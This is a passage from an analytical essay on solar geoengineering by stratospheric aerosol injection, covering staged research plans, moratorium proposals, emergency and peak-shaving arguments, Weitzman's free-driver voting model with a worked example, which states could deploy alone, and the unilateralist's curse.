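| 1. Aerosol microphysics | Do small outdoor experiments confirm the processes in the models? | 4–8 years | $70–150 million | About 25% |
| 2. Stratospheric distribution | Do the particles spread around the globe as predicted? | 4–11 years | $270 million–$1.14 billion | About 66% |
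| 3. Monitored cooling | Do the effects match predictions as cooling begins? | Ongoing | Not yet estimated | No figure |

The first three phases would cost between $370 million and about $1.4 billion. If each began only after the previous one had finished, they would take 10 to 22 years. A government that wanted cooling within a few years probably wouldn't wait for them.

The percentages refer to how much cooling a given amount of sulphur would produce, on which five climate models differed by a factor of more than two. Better knowledge of this would make it easier to choose a dose, but would not show whether a particular region would lose its monsoon, which many governments would most want to know. Reflective allows three to five years for studying monsoons and similar periods for crops and ice sheets, but its overview gives no comparable estimate of how much those studies would reduce uncertainty.

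Phase 1 is an experiment in the ordinary sense. Phase 3 is deployment, even if scientists measure everything, because its purpose is to cool the planet and it would affect everyone. Phase 2 is harder to classify. It needs enough sulphur for instruments to track around the world, which might not noticeably change the temperature but would put particles above countries that had never agreed to the test. Reflective places gates in the sequence. It describes the roadmap as a research plan rather than a governance framework, and wants others to develop the governance in parallel.

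In a 2026 preprint, *Exit ramps crucial for outdoor testing of stratospheric aerosol injection*, Gregory Nemet found that early deployment scenarios involve about ten million times as much material as the largest planned experiments, according to the newsletter Solar Geoengineering Updates (2026). Nemet thinks tests of intermediate size could reduce scientific and political uncertainty, but warns that they may also make deployment more likely.

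Another proposal in the same newsletter shows how broadly the word "test" can be used. Roderick Hyde describes a hose, held up by balloons, that would deliver 100,000 tonnes of sulphur a year to the stratosphere. According to the newsletter's summary, a single hose could support "small-scale" field tests. That much sulphur is equivalent to 200,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, between one-eightieth and one-fortieth of the amount that produces 1 °C of cooling in models. By rough scaling, one hose would cause one or two hundredths of a degree of cooling, too little to distinguish from natural variation. But 40 to 80 such hoses would make up a full programme, so a successful trial would leave its operator with a working piece of the deployment system.

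This is why Nemet and others want "exit ramps", points at which a programme must stop unless it can justify going further. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Vanishing Arctic Ice* recommends small, time-limited field studies with independent monitoring and clear stop conditions. Erbach describes another proposal, modelled on clinical trials, in which a medicine must pass one stage before researchers give it to more people. The comparison fails as the tests grow, because a patient can refuse to join a trial and a regulator can refuse to license the drug, but nobody could opt out of a global SAI test and no regulator has authority over one.

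Researchers do sometimes stop. The Arctic Ice Project, which studied spreading reflective material on sea ice, closed in January 2025 after laboratory toxicity tests showed that the material needed more study. Its board also doubted that it could raise enough money and cited widespread scepticism about geoengineering. The closure is somewhat reassuring, but a poorly funded nonprofit is easier to close than a national programme with its own aircraft. A useful stopping rule would have to specify in advance which results end the work, such as a given loss of ozone, and leave the decision to people whose jobs do not depend on continuing. It would also have to apply early, before a sudden stop could cause termination shock.

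### Who supports a moratorium, and on what terms

Several official and expert bodies now want to bar deployment but allow some research, though they disagree about how much. The Climate Overshoot Commission, a non-governmental initiative, took an early version of this position in September 2023, when it recommended research and international discussion alongside a moratorium on deployment. The moratorium would also cover large outdoor experiments that risked significant harm across borders.

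The European Commission's scientific advisers reached a similar view in December 2024. They proposed an EU-wide moratorium on use and wanted the EU to argue for non-use in global negotiations. They also supported responsible research into the full range of effects, including questions of justice, with a review of the evidence every five to ten years.

In April 2026 the EU's member governments used the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on EU energy and climate diplomacy* (2026) to call for a moratorium on deployment. They were much less definite about research than the advisers, and promised only to keep discussing possible international governance, "including research related aspects". That wording leaves room for countries such as Germany that fund no solar geoengineering research.

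The science academies of the G7 countries addressed only the Arctic. In *The Global Arctic* (S7 Academies, May 2026), they wrote that the G7 "could consider supporting" a moratorium on deployment and large-scale field experiments there "at this time". DSG's timeline describes this more strongly, as a recommendation that the G7 support a moratorium.

The Latin American and Caribbean Parliament went further in June, asking national parliaments to limit or prohibit large-scale experiments. It also called for binding international rules, with a moratorium on deployment until there is conclusive evidence of safety.

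These proposals are vague about the conditions for lifting a moratorium. The Latin American condition may be impossible to satisfy, since some effects would show up only after deployment. The Council sets no condition of its own but refers to decisions under the Convention on Biological Diversity that require an adequate scientific basis and consideration of the risks. The regular reviews the European advisers propose are more practical because they would at least force governments to re-examine the evidence, though the advisers do not specify how much would be enough.

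The British government supports research more openly than the other governments discussed here. *Geoengineering* (McCarthy, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament in July 2025, ruled out any plans to deploy. The government's official position, released on 29 September 2026, repeats this and supports responsible research into risks and impacts, according to DSG. A later government could change this national policy without asking anyone else.

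## The case for deployment, in an emergency or gradually

People who would consider deploying SAI make two different arguments. One is that governments should hold SAI in reserve and use it only in a climate emergency. The other is that they should start before any emergency, at a low dose, to limit warming while emissions fall. A government could accept either argument and reject the other, because those who want a reserve hope never to use it, whereas gradual deployment would mean many decades of flights.

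### SAI as an emergency measure

Supporters who speak of an emergency usually mean a tipping point, a threshold beyond which change in part of the Earth system becomes self-sustaining. As the Greenland ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Supporters also fear the collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the system of currents that carries warm water north and helps keep northern Europe mild.

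SAI would work as an emergency measure only if governments recognised the emergency in time, cooled the planet quickly enough, and could then halt or reverse the damage. The evidence casts doubt on all three conditions.

In *The interaction of solar radiation modification with Earth system tipping elements*, Futerman, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 systems that might tip or amplify warming. They consider it impossible to predict precisely when tipping will begin. A government would therefore have to act on a warning that might be false, or wait until the change was under way.

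The particles would cool the planet quickly once they were in the stratosphere, as they did after Pinatubo erupted, but getting them there would take longer. Dakota Gruener, who runs Reflective, told Roberts (2026), in *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*, that no existing aircraft can carry large loads to 22 kilometres, the altitude most model studies assume. In a Carnegie Endowment (2024) interview, Cynthia Scharf, who works on the governance of solar geoengineering, estimated that it would take about ten years, perhaps less if a major power ordered it. Existing aircraft could start sooner at high latitudes, but a government that used them only in the north would risk drought in the Sahel. For deployment to be a ready and reasonably safe option in an emergency, someone would therefore have to build the fleet years beforehand.

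Even a prompt response might not undo the damage. In *Flawed Emergency Intervention*, Pflüger, Wieners and colleagues (2024) simulated a world with very high emissions. In one run, SAI began in 2020 and held warming at 1.5 °C, while in another it began in 2080 and brought a much hotter planet back to 1.5 °C. The late start cooled the surface within a few years, but heat stayed in the deep ocean, where it would keep raising sea levels. The AMOC stopped weakening but did not recover.

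Fresh water was the main obstacle to recovery. The AMOC depends partly on cold, salty surface water sinking in the North Atlantic, and by about 2060 that water had become too fresh and light to sink. Cooling that began in 2080 made it denser, but not enough for the sinking to return in more than one year of the simulation. Cooling that began in 2020 preserved the sinking east of Greenland and delayed its loss to the west by about a decade. These results come from one model under extreme emissions and cover only the first twenty years after the late start, so a slower recovery remains possible.

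SAI could still help in other emergencies. In a run of lethal heatwaves or failed harvests, people would need surface cooling, and SAI would provide it quickly. Ice sheets respond so slowly that they may tip only if high temperatures last a long time, which leaves more room for a late response. The reserve argument is weakest for abrupt changes in the ocean, one of the dangers its supporters cite most often.

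### Gardiner's objection to "arming the future"

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gave the best-known criticism of the reserve argument in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?* (2010). He examines the argument that the world will probably fail to cut emissions enough, and that people may then have to choose between catastrophe and geoengineering. According to this argument, both are bad, but they should choose geoengineering because it is less bad, and they will be able to do so only if research starts now.

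Gardiner doubts that the choice would be so simple. To justify deployment, decision-makers would have to know that very serious harm was close, that only geoengineering was likely to prevent it, and that the side effects would be minor by comparison. He thinks they are unlikely to know all of this. A generation worried about its descendants could also prepare in other ways, such as by starting a crash programme in clean energy or a fund for climate refugees.

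Gardiner's deeper objection is about responsibility, because the people who would face the terrible choice are not the people now helping to create it. If the present generation continues to emit and leaves behind a risky technology, it may feel it has done its duty when it has mostly passed on the problem. He also denies that picking the lesser evil always settles what one ought to do. Some choices, such as a parent's choice of which child to save, may morally stain whoever makes them, even if the alternative was worse.

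Defenders reply that if the choice were really between catastrophe and a less harmful intervention, refusing to intervene would sacrifice other people to avoid doing wrong oneself. *Re-Thinking the Unthinkable* (Preston, 2011) considers whether lesser-evil reasoning could suspend the strong presumption in environmental ethics against engineering the climate. Defenders can add that withholding the technology would punish future people for their ancestors' emissions.

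Their reply is convincing about what to do in the imagined emergency. Gardiner also seems to ask for too much certainty, since doctors and fire crews act on probabilities. But the reply does not show that the emergency is likely to take this form. If late cooling cannot restart the AMOC, a government that had waited for its collapse would face a catastrophe whether or not it deployed SAI.

### What an emergency would do to consent

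Critics also fear that governments would use a declared emergency to justify acting without other countries' permission. Governments often claim wider powers in a crisis, and Gardiner notes that despots have often appealed to the lesser evil. A government that declared an emergency and deployed SAI would also be deciding for countries that saw no emergency. For example, an AMOC collapse would directly threaten Iceland, but SAI flights to prevent it could change rainfall in Niger.

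Emergency powers are easier to accept when they expire, but an SAI programme that was masking a lot of warming could not safely expire because of termination shock. One government's decision in a single bad year could therefore bind everyone for generations.

Some defenders answer that states should agree on the rules in advance. Renaissance Philanthropy's *A bold research initiative to stabilize the Arctic* compares the problem to disaster planning, which needs equipment and stockpiles but also agreements on who acts, when and on whose authority. The organisation, which has raised $6.5 million for a research programme, the Arctic Stabilization Initiative, says the Arctic has neither. An advance agreement would largely meet the objection about consent, but states would have to define the emergency that triggers action, which is difficult when nobody can say exactly when tipping begins. They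 have so far struggled to agree even on an expert group.

### Shaving the peak off warming

The gradual approach, called peak-shaving, uses SAI to hold the temperature at a chosen level until carbon dioxide removal brings the underlying warming down. The figures below are illustrative.

| Year | Warming without SAI | Cooling from SAI | Warming people would experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 1.8 °C | 0 °C | 1.8 °C |
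| 2060 | 2.1 °C | 0.3 °C | 1.8 °C |
| 2080 | 2.3 °C | 0.5 °C | 1.8 °C |
| 2110 | 2.0 °C | 0.2 °C | 1.8 °C |
| 2135 | 1.8 °C | 0 °C | 1.8 °C |

In this example, net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero in 2080. The programme would then need 4 to 8 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, half as much as a full degree of cooling would require. Afterwards the dose could shrink, but only as fast as people removed carbon dioxide from the atmosphere.

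Peak-shaving, which advocates call temporary, would outlast everyone who approved it, because removing enough carbon dioxide to end it would take so long. The IPCC's central estimate is that each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide changes the temperature by about 0.45 °C, so reversing 0.5 °C of warming would mean removing about 1,100 billion tonnes. The table assumes removal of 20 billion tonnes a year, roughly half of what the world now emits, and the programme still lasts 95 years. At 10 billion tonnes a year, it would last until about 2190. People currently remove about 2 billion tonnes a year, mostly with forests.

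### Whether starting early is safer than waiting

Advocates of starting early argue mainly that preventing a system from tipping is easier than reversing the change afterwards. Futerman and colleagues found that SAI would probably weaken at least some of the causes of tipping in 9 of the 15 systems they assessed, compared with the same emissions without SAI. In four others, they could not tell whether SAI would help or harm, and they did not rate the evidence as strong for any system. They also assumed a well-run programme that cools the planet fairly evenly. In the Amazon, where rainfall and deforestation matter as well as heat, SAI could make tipping more likely in some areas even if it reduced the overall risk.

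A slow start would also avoid a sudden drop in temperature, which might itself harm ecosystems. Because the cooling from a given dose is so uncertain, it makes sense for operators to begin with a small one and learn from the measured result.

However, a gradual start offers less opportunity to learn than it might seem. A tenth of a degree of cooling would be hard to distinguish from natural swings in global temperature, and a change in one region's rainfall would be even harder to detect. Some harms might become clear only when the programme was large. In the example above, SAI would be masking 0.5 °C of warming by 2080, enough to make termination shock a danger. Operators could stop easily while the dose was low, but they might not yet know of any reason to stop.

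*Kicking the Can Down the Road* (Brody, Visioni and colleagues, 2024) compared programmes that began in 2035 and 2045 under moderate emissions and aimed for the same temperature, about 1.4 °C above pre-industrial levels. The later programme needed about 20% more sulphur dioxide a year, even after it had reached the target, because the Earth had absorbed extra heat during the delay. But by 2055 to 2069 the two climates were much alike, with few and small differences in rainfall and no significant difference in the strength of the AMOC.

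The researchers had run the 2045 programme at a slightly lower target than they intended, so they estimated the matching 2035 case by interpolating between two other sets of simulations. They warn that their model may not adequately represent tipping points. With those reservations, the study suggests that a ten-year delay would do far less harm than the sixty-year delay Pflüger and colleagues simulated. Waiting would also reduce the harm to ozone. Concern about tipping points is a good reason not to postpone the decision for half a century, but it does little to justify skipping a decade of research.

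Peak-shaving also depends on governments continuing to cut emissions and cooperating for a century. *The chimera of cooperative climate intervention*, a June 2026 conference paper on solar geoengineering in an unstable international order, criticises modellers for tending to study ideal scenarios. In July, a former adviser to President Trump said that embracing research on the technology might give fossil fuels a temporary lifeline (Hiar, 2026, *Trump ally floats Republican pitch for sun-blocking technologies*). If that lifeline delayed the fall in emissions, the peak would be higher and the programme longer. A state that acted alone could also depart from the schedule its scientists had modelled.

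### Who makes these arguments now

In northern countries, concern that the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) could collapse has strengthened the emergency argument. In 2025 Iceland's government classed a possible collapse as a national security risk. Gunnarsson (2026), in *Iceland and the AMOC*, explores whether the country's statements could prompt it to take a leading role in solar geoengineering research, though that would fall well short of supporting deployment.

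Some people openly advocate cooling before an emergency. Graeme Taylor and six colleagues argue in the 2026 paper *Managing climate overshoot* that emission cuts and carbon removal may be too slow to prevent dangerous tipping points. They suggest that carefully governed cooling could supplement both, according to Solar Geoengineering Updates (2026). In September a scientist told a New York panel that the world should treat solar geoengineering as a serious option (Frontiers, *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel*, 2026).

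Many others stop short of recommending use. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want to Talk About Solar Geoengineering and You Should Too!* describes under-researched technologies that "could buy us more time to decarbonize". Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, writes that the world can neither casually dismiss nor casually embrace SAI, and Reflective takes no position on deployment. Companies that hope to sell cooling have a more direct interest in early deployment.

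Support for deployment is rare among climate scientists. The German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* surveyed about 300 of them in 2025, and only 6% supported sulphur-based SAI as climate policy, according to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (November'2025)* (2025). In the same survey, 16% saw solar geoengineering as a potentially meaningful part of managing climate risk.

Supporters of faster work on solar geoengineering are better funded and organised than they were a few years ago. On 12 and 13 October 2026, Advanced Research for Climate Emergencies (ARC), a Renaissance Philanthropy programme, held the Global Risk and Stabilization Summit in Reykjavik. More than 250 people from six continents attended, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). Joshua Elliott, who directs ARC, told the outlet that the world had "blown past every possible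 reasonable threshold" at which existing climate strategy could lead to a safe future.

The summit's public aims were about research and preparation, not a date for deployment. ARC's *The Global Risk and Stabilization Summit* lists aims such as pooling knowledge of catastrophic risks and identifying open questions. The organisers also wanted to help the field grow "by orders of magnitude" in money and people by 2035, according to a description reproduced in SRM360's *The Global Risk and Stabilization Summit 2026*. Growth on that scale could produce much better evidence, but it would also add to the lock-in that the non-use campaign fears.

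Participants disagreed about how fast to go. In DSG's *Big ambitions, bigger questions*, Whitney Peterson and Shuchi Talati welcomed the wider interest but wrote that some participants pressed to move faster "with fewer constraints". They reported that nearly every conversation came back to solar geoengineering. ARC had offered travel money to Indigenous, youth and Global South leaders, but people from the Global South and climate-vulnerable communities made up a small share of those present. Arctic communities' authority and consent were less prominent at the summit than at a larger Arctic gathering in the city days earlier, where they had been central.

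## Whether one state would deploy alone

A moratorium or a non-use agreement would achieve little if one state could ignore it and cool the planet anyway. The worry that a state might do so comes largely from economists, who noticed that SAI looks cheap compared with cutting emissions. Thomas Schelling argued in 1996 that this low cost reverses the usual climate problem, and in 2008 Scott Barrett called the economics of geoengineering "incredible". In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015), Martin Weitzman built a formal model on their observation.

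### What it would cost

Weitzman used a figure of about $8 billion a year, based on a 2012 engineering study, for offsetting the warming projected this century. Other estimates are higher. *Cooling the planet on credit*, an article from the European Corporate Governance Institute, gives perhaps $10–20 billion a year at scale. SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI* and Horton, Smith and Keith's *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (2025) both give tens of billions a year to build and operate the aircraft. A $20 billion programme would cost about 2% of United States defence spending in 2023, 7% of China's and 18% of Russia's, based on the budgets cited in the 2025 paper.

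These direct costs exclude compensation for failed harvests and any response by other states. They also mostly assume sulphur. Researchers have considered solid particles such as calcite, partly because they might do less harm to ozone, but *Engineering and logistical concerns add practical limitations to stratospheric aerosol injection strategies* finds that practical problems affect solids more than sulphate. The Debrief reported that the cost could rise about tenfold if solids needed ten times as many flights as models suggest. A state that acted alone because SAI was cheap would therefore probably use sulphur and accept the damage to ozone.

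### The free-driver model

A free rider enjoys a benefit that others pay for, so too little of it is provided. Weitzman uses "free driver" for the opposite problem, in which one actor does more of something cheap than everyone else wants.

In the model, each nation has a preferred level of SAI, x, which may be zero, but the whole world gets a single level, y. Each of a nation's citizens loses λ for every unit by which y exceeds x, or 1 − λ for every unit by which it falls short. Weitzman sets λ above one half because he thinks too much SAI is likely to be more dangerous than too little, though he accepts that the reverse could be true in some circumstances.

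Suppose there are no rules and the level of solar geoengineering stands at 3. A nation that wants 6 can add 3 units at no cost, and nations that want less cannot remove the particles. If no nation wants more than 6, none can then do better by changing only its own behaviour, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. The outcome is always the highest level any nation wants, however few people want it.

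To find the best level for the world as a whole, Weitzman adds up everyone's losses and looks for the smallest total. Let F(y) be the share of people who want y or less. A small increase above y costs each of them λ per unit and saves everyone else 1 − λ per unit. The average loss therefore changes, per unit of increase, by

λF(y) − (1 − λ)(1 − F(y)) = F(y) − (1 − λ).

While F(y) is below 1 − λ, this number is negative, so an increase reduces the total loss. Once F(y) reaches 1 − λ, a further increase no longer helps. The best level is therefore the lowest one at which the share of people who want no more is at least 1 − λ.

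A vote can find this level without anyone measuring losses if raising the level requires a share λ of the votes and lowering it requires only 1 − λ. A share 1 − F(y) of voters want more than y and so favour a small increase. Leaving ties aside, they have enough votes only when F(y) is below 1 − λ, which is exactly when an increase reduces the total loss. The same reasoning applies to cuts, and Weitzman proves that no larger change can win a vote against the best level either. If λ is one half, this is ordinary majority voting, which settles on the level that the middle voter wants.

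### An example with five nations

For example, suppose five nations with equal populations want 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6 units of SAI. If λ is 0.7, an excess does a little more than twice as much harm as an equal shortfall.

| Level of SAI | Share of people wanting no more | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.72 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.72 |
| 3 | 80% | 1.02 |
| 6 | 100% | 2.52 |

Without rules, the nation that wants a level of 6 imposes it. The other four get 6, 5, 4 and 3 units more than they want, or 18 in all. Each excess unit is a loss of 0.7, so the average loss across the five nations is 2.52. The best level is 1, the lowest level at which more than 30% of the nations want no more. At that level, the nation wanting 0 loses 0.7. The three that want more fall short by a total of 8 units and lose 0.3 for each, or 2.4 in all. The average loss is then 0.62, slightly less than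 if no one deployed.

Under Weitzman's rule, an increase needs 70% of the votes and a cut needs 30%.

| Proposed change | Nations in favour, by the level they want | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 | 1, 2, 3 and 6 | 80% | Passes |
| From 1 to 2 | 2, 3 and 6 | 60% | Fails |
| From 1 to 3 | 3 and 6 | 40% | Fails |
| From 1 to 6 | 6 | 20% | Fails |
| From 1 to 0 | 0 | 20% | Fails |

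In this example, the free driver does three and a half times as much harm as doing nothing, but that result depends on the numbers chosen. Weitzman concedes in a footnote that the free driver's level might be better for the world than none. If the five nations wanted 4, 5, 6, 6 and 6 units, for example, a level of 6 would cause an average loss of 0.42, against 1.62 for doing nothing. With λ at 0.7, the best level in the model would be no SAI at all if at least 30% of people wanted none.

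The harm a free driver would do therefore depends on how much nations disagree about the right amount of cooling, and there is little evidence about that. Aarti Gupta counts close to sixty countries that have called for non-use or something like it, which suggests they want no solar geoengineering. Governments that might want some cooling have not said how much.

### What the model leaves out

The free-driver outcome requires that SAI cost its operator nothing, that the operator face no penalties, and that nobody else be able to cancel the cooling. Weitzman assumes all three. He also assumes that each nation knows what is good for it, so the harm in his model comes from differing preferences rather than from mistakes.

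The voting result needs stronger assumptions. Losses must rise in a straight line, and every citizen of every nation must have the same λ and lose equally from each unit. Weitzman admits he has no strong justification for this. It matters because a vote counts how many people want more cooling but not how badly they need it. If the nation wanting 6 faced famine, and each unit of shortfall hurt its people ten times as much as it hurt others, the level with the smallest total loss would be 6, but the vote would still stop at 1.

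A single number for a programme's size also cannot show where the particles go. Two programmes of the same size could have very different effects if one injected sulphur in both hemispheres and the other only in the north, which might dry out the Sahel. The model includes no harm from sudden change, even though under the voting rule a minority could shut down a large programme overnight and cause termination shock.

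Weitzman nevertheless proposed a real institution based on the rule. In *Thinking about SG*, a 2018 talk on the same idea, he called this institution a World Climate Assembly. Countries would have votes in proportion to population, with three quarters of the votes needed to increase SAI and one quarter to reduce it. The three-quarters threshold is appropriate if too much SAI does three times as much harm as too little by the same amount.

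India and China each have more than a sixth of the world's people, so together they could block any increase and force any reduction. The United States would have about 4% of the votes, and it is hard to see why it would accept that. Weitzman had no good answer to why a country would give up its freedom to act, and he readily called the proposal naive. He argued more modestly that SAI may be slightly easier to govern than emissions, since states would not first have to agree on who pays for what. That seems right about the direct costs, but states would still have to argue about compensation.

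### Why a state might look for partners

Josh Horton has long argued that the fear of a lone deployer is exaggerated. In *Geoengineering and the Myth of Unilateralism* (2011), he argued that SAI pushes states to cooperate, because uncoordinated programmes would interfere with one another and opponents could act to cancel the cooling.

Horton's *Unilateral Deployment* (SRM360, 2024) also compares the benefits and harms to a state of acting alone. The state would share the benefits with the whole world, wait years for them and be unsure of their size. Sanctions or even military strikes would hurt that state alone, and immediately. Horton concludes that a powerful state that wanted SAI would more likely build a coalition or seek a global agreement.

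This is a good reply to Weitzman's model, which includes no penalties. In the five-nation example, the nation that wants 6 reduces its loss by 1.5 when it raises the level from 1 to 6. A penalty greater than 1.5 would outweigh that gain. Whether a state becomes a free driver then depends on how other states would respond and on whether its leaders expect that response. Leaders sometimes accept such penalties, as Russia's did when they invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite explicit threats of sanctions.

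Horton's comparison also assumes that a state would deploy mainly to cool the climate. In a later paper, *Solar Geoengineering as a Status Symbol in International Politics*, Horton (2026) argues that a conspicuous and exclusive SAI programme could advertise a country's power, and that seeking status would make bigger deployments more likely. A government seeking status would have less reason to share the programme with partners, since sharing would make it less exclusive.

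There are some signs that governments have begun to consider more than geoengineering's effect on temperature. *Weather sovereignty* (Kelkar, 2026) describes Washington and Beijing as starting to treat atmospheric modification as a matter of national security. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) finds that states and companies increasingly appear to be seeking a strategic advantage from geoengineering. Neither observation means that a government plans to deploy, but rivalry could make cooperation harder and make restraint look like weakness.

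Even a state that wanted partners might not want many. In a 2013 study, Katharine Ricke, Juan Moreno-Cruz and Ken Caldeira used climate model results to build a game in which regions preferred different amounts of SAI. They found that countries had an incentive to form the smallest coalition powerful enough to deploy, and then to keep others out. New members help an emissions agreement by sharing the burden, but an SAI coalition hardly needs their money, and their preferences may differ from those of existing members. The nations wanting 3 and 6 in the example would have little reason to admit the one wanting 0.

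Horton's argument is more reassuring about a state acting entirely alone than about deployment without broad agreement, since, as he acknowledges, a small club could deploy with as little regard for the rest of the world as a single state. Diao, Keys and colleagues (2025) take a lone deployer more seriously because they expect global cooperation to be difficult. They combine game theory with climate modelling to identify states that might plausibly start deploying and explore the climate that could follow.

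### Which states could override opposition

Horton and colleagues asked which states could cool the planet by 1 °C by 2050 without substantial help. Such a programme would inject 1 to 10 million tonnes of sulphur a year, using a fleet of just under a hundred to several hundred specialised aircraft. No such aircraft exist, so the researchers looked for countries with major aerospace manufacturers and found ten: the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, India and Brazil.

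The operator would also need secure airbases in the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres. Six of the ten states already have access to them, although Russia's access depends on its position in Syria and Africa. India may be close enough to the equator to manage. Germany, Japan and Canada have no suitable access, but are rich and influential enough that they might obtain it.

The paper's count of ten countries may be too high. In *New Paper on US, China, and Big Geoengineering* (2025), an online discussion of the paper, the climate researcher Douglas MacMartin asked why it included countries that do not make aircraft engines. The paper's list of leading manufacturers includes makers of both airframes and engines in only five countries (the United States, China, Russia, France and Germany). The other five would have to develop the missing part or buy it abroad, and a foreign supplier's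 government could block the sale.

A state needs more than technical ability to deploy if other governments object. Horton and colleagues argue that only the United States and China have enough economic, diplomatic and military power to continue a large programme against strong opposition. They use India as an example of how the two could stop any other state. China could cut off the ingredients that India's drug industry depends on, or press Russia to withhold parts for India's weapons, and either superpower could attack India's digital networks. The researchers think it is impossible to know in advance whether the United States and China could stop each other.

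They support this with three episodes from the Cold War. When the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted scientific research in Antarctica to continue, three countries that feared for their territorial claims gave way. When the superpowers disagreed, one of them went ahead. In 1963 the US Air Force put a belt of tiny copper needles into orbit to test a military radio system, despite a Soviet threat to destroy the belt.

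The third episode concerns nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned among themselves in 1963. France and China refused to join the treaty but eventually stopped testing above ground. Horton and colleagues treat this as evidence that joint opposition from the superpowers works. That opposition took years to work, with France testing until 1974 and China, then far weaker than it is now, until 1980. The United States also appears to have helped both countries move their tests underground, and SAI has no underground equivalent. A state that resisted pressure for 11 or 17 years could build an SAI programme so large that stopping it suddenly would cause termination shock, making other governments more reluctant to force it to stop.

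The case for a two-country monopoly also assumes that both superpowers would care. The researchers accept that other capable states would have more freedom to act if neither superpower had strong views.

### Slower and smaller programmes

Horton and colleagues chose an extreme scenario, cooling the planet by 1 °C by mid-century. This would lower temperatures by about 0.5 °C per decade, more than twice the rate at which the planet is now warming. They do not think anyone should attempt it, but chose it because some influential commentators have discussed something similar. They say their conclusions apply only to this scenario.

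A slower programme would give a state more time to develop aircraft and acquire bases, so a country that began a twenty-year effort in the 2030s might not need to be on today's list. A slower programme would also give opponents longer to organise. The journalist James Temple reports that research is already moving beyond computer simulations to the detailed design work a real programme would need.

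Cooling the planet by a tenth of a degree would require about 180 take-offs a day, by rough scaling from the estimate of 1,800 for 1 °C. Horton and colleagues think each of the ten states could begin a programme that affects the stratosphere worldwide but is small enough for its operator to deny causing significant harm across borders. The superpowers might not consider such a programme worth a confrontation, and once it was running, governments could become more or less supportive of stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI).

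The five-nation example suggests why a small initial deployment might succeed where a large one would not. Four of the five nations prefer a level of 1 to nothing, so a state that stopped there would have the support of most nations, even if it had consulted none of them. Three prefer 2 to 1, but only two prefer 3 to 2. Opposition grows with the dose, so a deployer could establish a programme before meeting serious resistance. This would not hold if most nations wanted no SAI at all.

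A programme near the poles would not need new aircraft. Operators could modify existing ones, according to Wake Smith, one of Horton's co-authors, cited in Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024). That would open SAI to states that cannot design their own aircraft, though cooling only the Arctic would endanger the Sahel.

In the fictional security scenario *Climate Intervention at High Latitudes*, set in 2030, a consortium of governments and companies led by Canada and the United Kingdom proposes urgent SAI over the Arctic to preserve sea ice and slow the melting of Greenland. The consortium wants to move quickly but also seeks other countries' support. A small group with existing aircraft and a sympathetic purpose is at least as plausible a first deployer as a superpower that sets out to cool the whole planet by a degree.

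### Companies, billionaires and balloons

A large company or a very rich person might be able to afford SAI but would struggle to obtain the aircraft. Aerospace manufacturers depend on their home governments for contracts and political support, and Horton and colleagues think these manufacturers would almost certainly refuse a project their government opposed. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (November 2026) likewise reported a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

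*Highly decentralized solar geoengineering* (Reynolds and Wagner, 2019) considers a method that would not need a manufacturer's help. Environmental groups or individuals might release sulphur from very large numbers of small balloons, perhaps with a state's tolerance or secret support. Kits for high-altitude balloons cost as little as $25, according to MIT Technology Review's *Climate activists with cheap balloons could create a DIY geoengineering nightmare*. Users would add a few kilograms of sulphur dioxide to the helium, and each balloon would burst above 20 kilometres. Organisers could recruit volunteers on social media and crowdfund the work.

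Reynolds and Wagner conclude that the method appears technically possible and economically feasible. But at 3 kilograms per balloon, cooling the planet by 1 °C would take roughly 3 to 5 billion balloons a year. Even a tenth of a degree would take around 270 to 530 million a year, or at least 700,000 a day, and the kits alone would cost $7–13 billion a year. Filling them would also require several times the world's annual helium production, though hydrogen could replace it. Volunteers are very unlikely to manage this without a government's help.

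Balloons could still cause political trouble well before they had any cooling effect. Reynolds and Wagner warn that states might find it too costly to control thousands of scattered releases. A government that wanted to see how others would react to SAI could also secretly sponsor the volunteers and deny responsibility for them.

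## The risk of acting on one's own estimate of the danger

A free driver in Weitzman's model knows what it wants, and harms others because they want something different. A government that wants what everyone else wants could also do harm if it wrongly concluded that SAI would leave the world better off. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that such a mistake becomes more likely as more actors are able to make it, a problem the paper calls the unilateralist's curse.

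"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" uses stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) as an example. Any of twenty nations could cool the planet with sulphate. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the temperature drops by almost 1 °C. All twenty want what is best for the world, but their estimates are imperfect and any one of them can act, so the most optimistic nation decides for the rest. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest estimate of the net benefit is probably too high, for the same reason that the winner of an auction has often overpaid.

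In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner in Australia, imported a dozen or two European rabbits, believing that a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits became the country's most reviled pest.

The unilateralist's curse and the free-driver problem need different remedies. Governments that share a goal will agree on what to do once they agree on the facts, so better information can resolve the curse. It would not stop a free driver, since a hot country and a cold one could accept the same forecast and still want different temperatures. Both problems might affect the same government's decision, and outsiders would struggle to tell them apart, because a state that wanted cooling for its own benefit would probably claim to be acting for the world.

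### How the chance of a mistake grows

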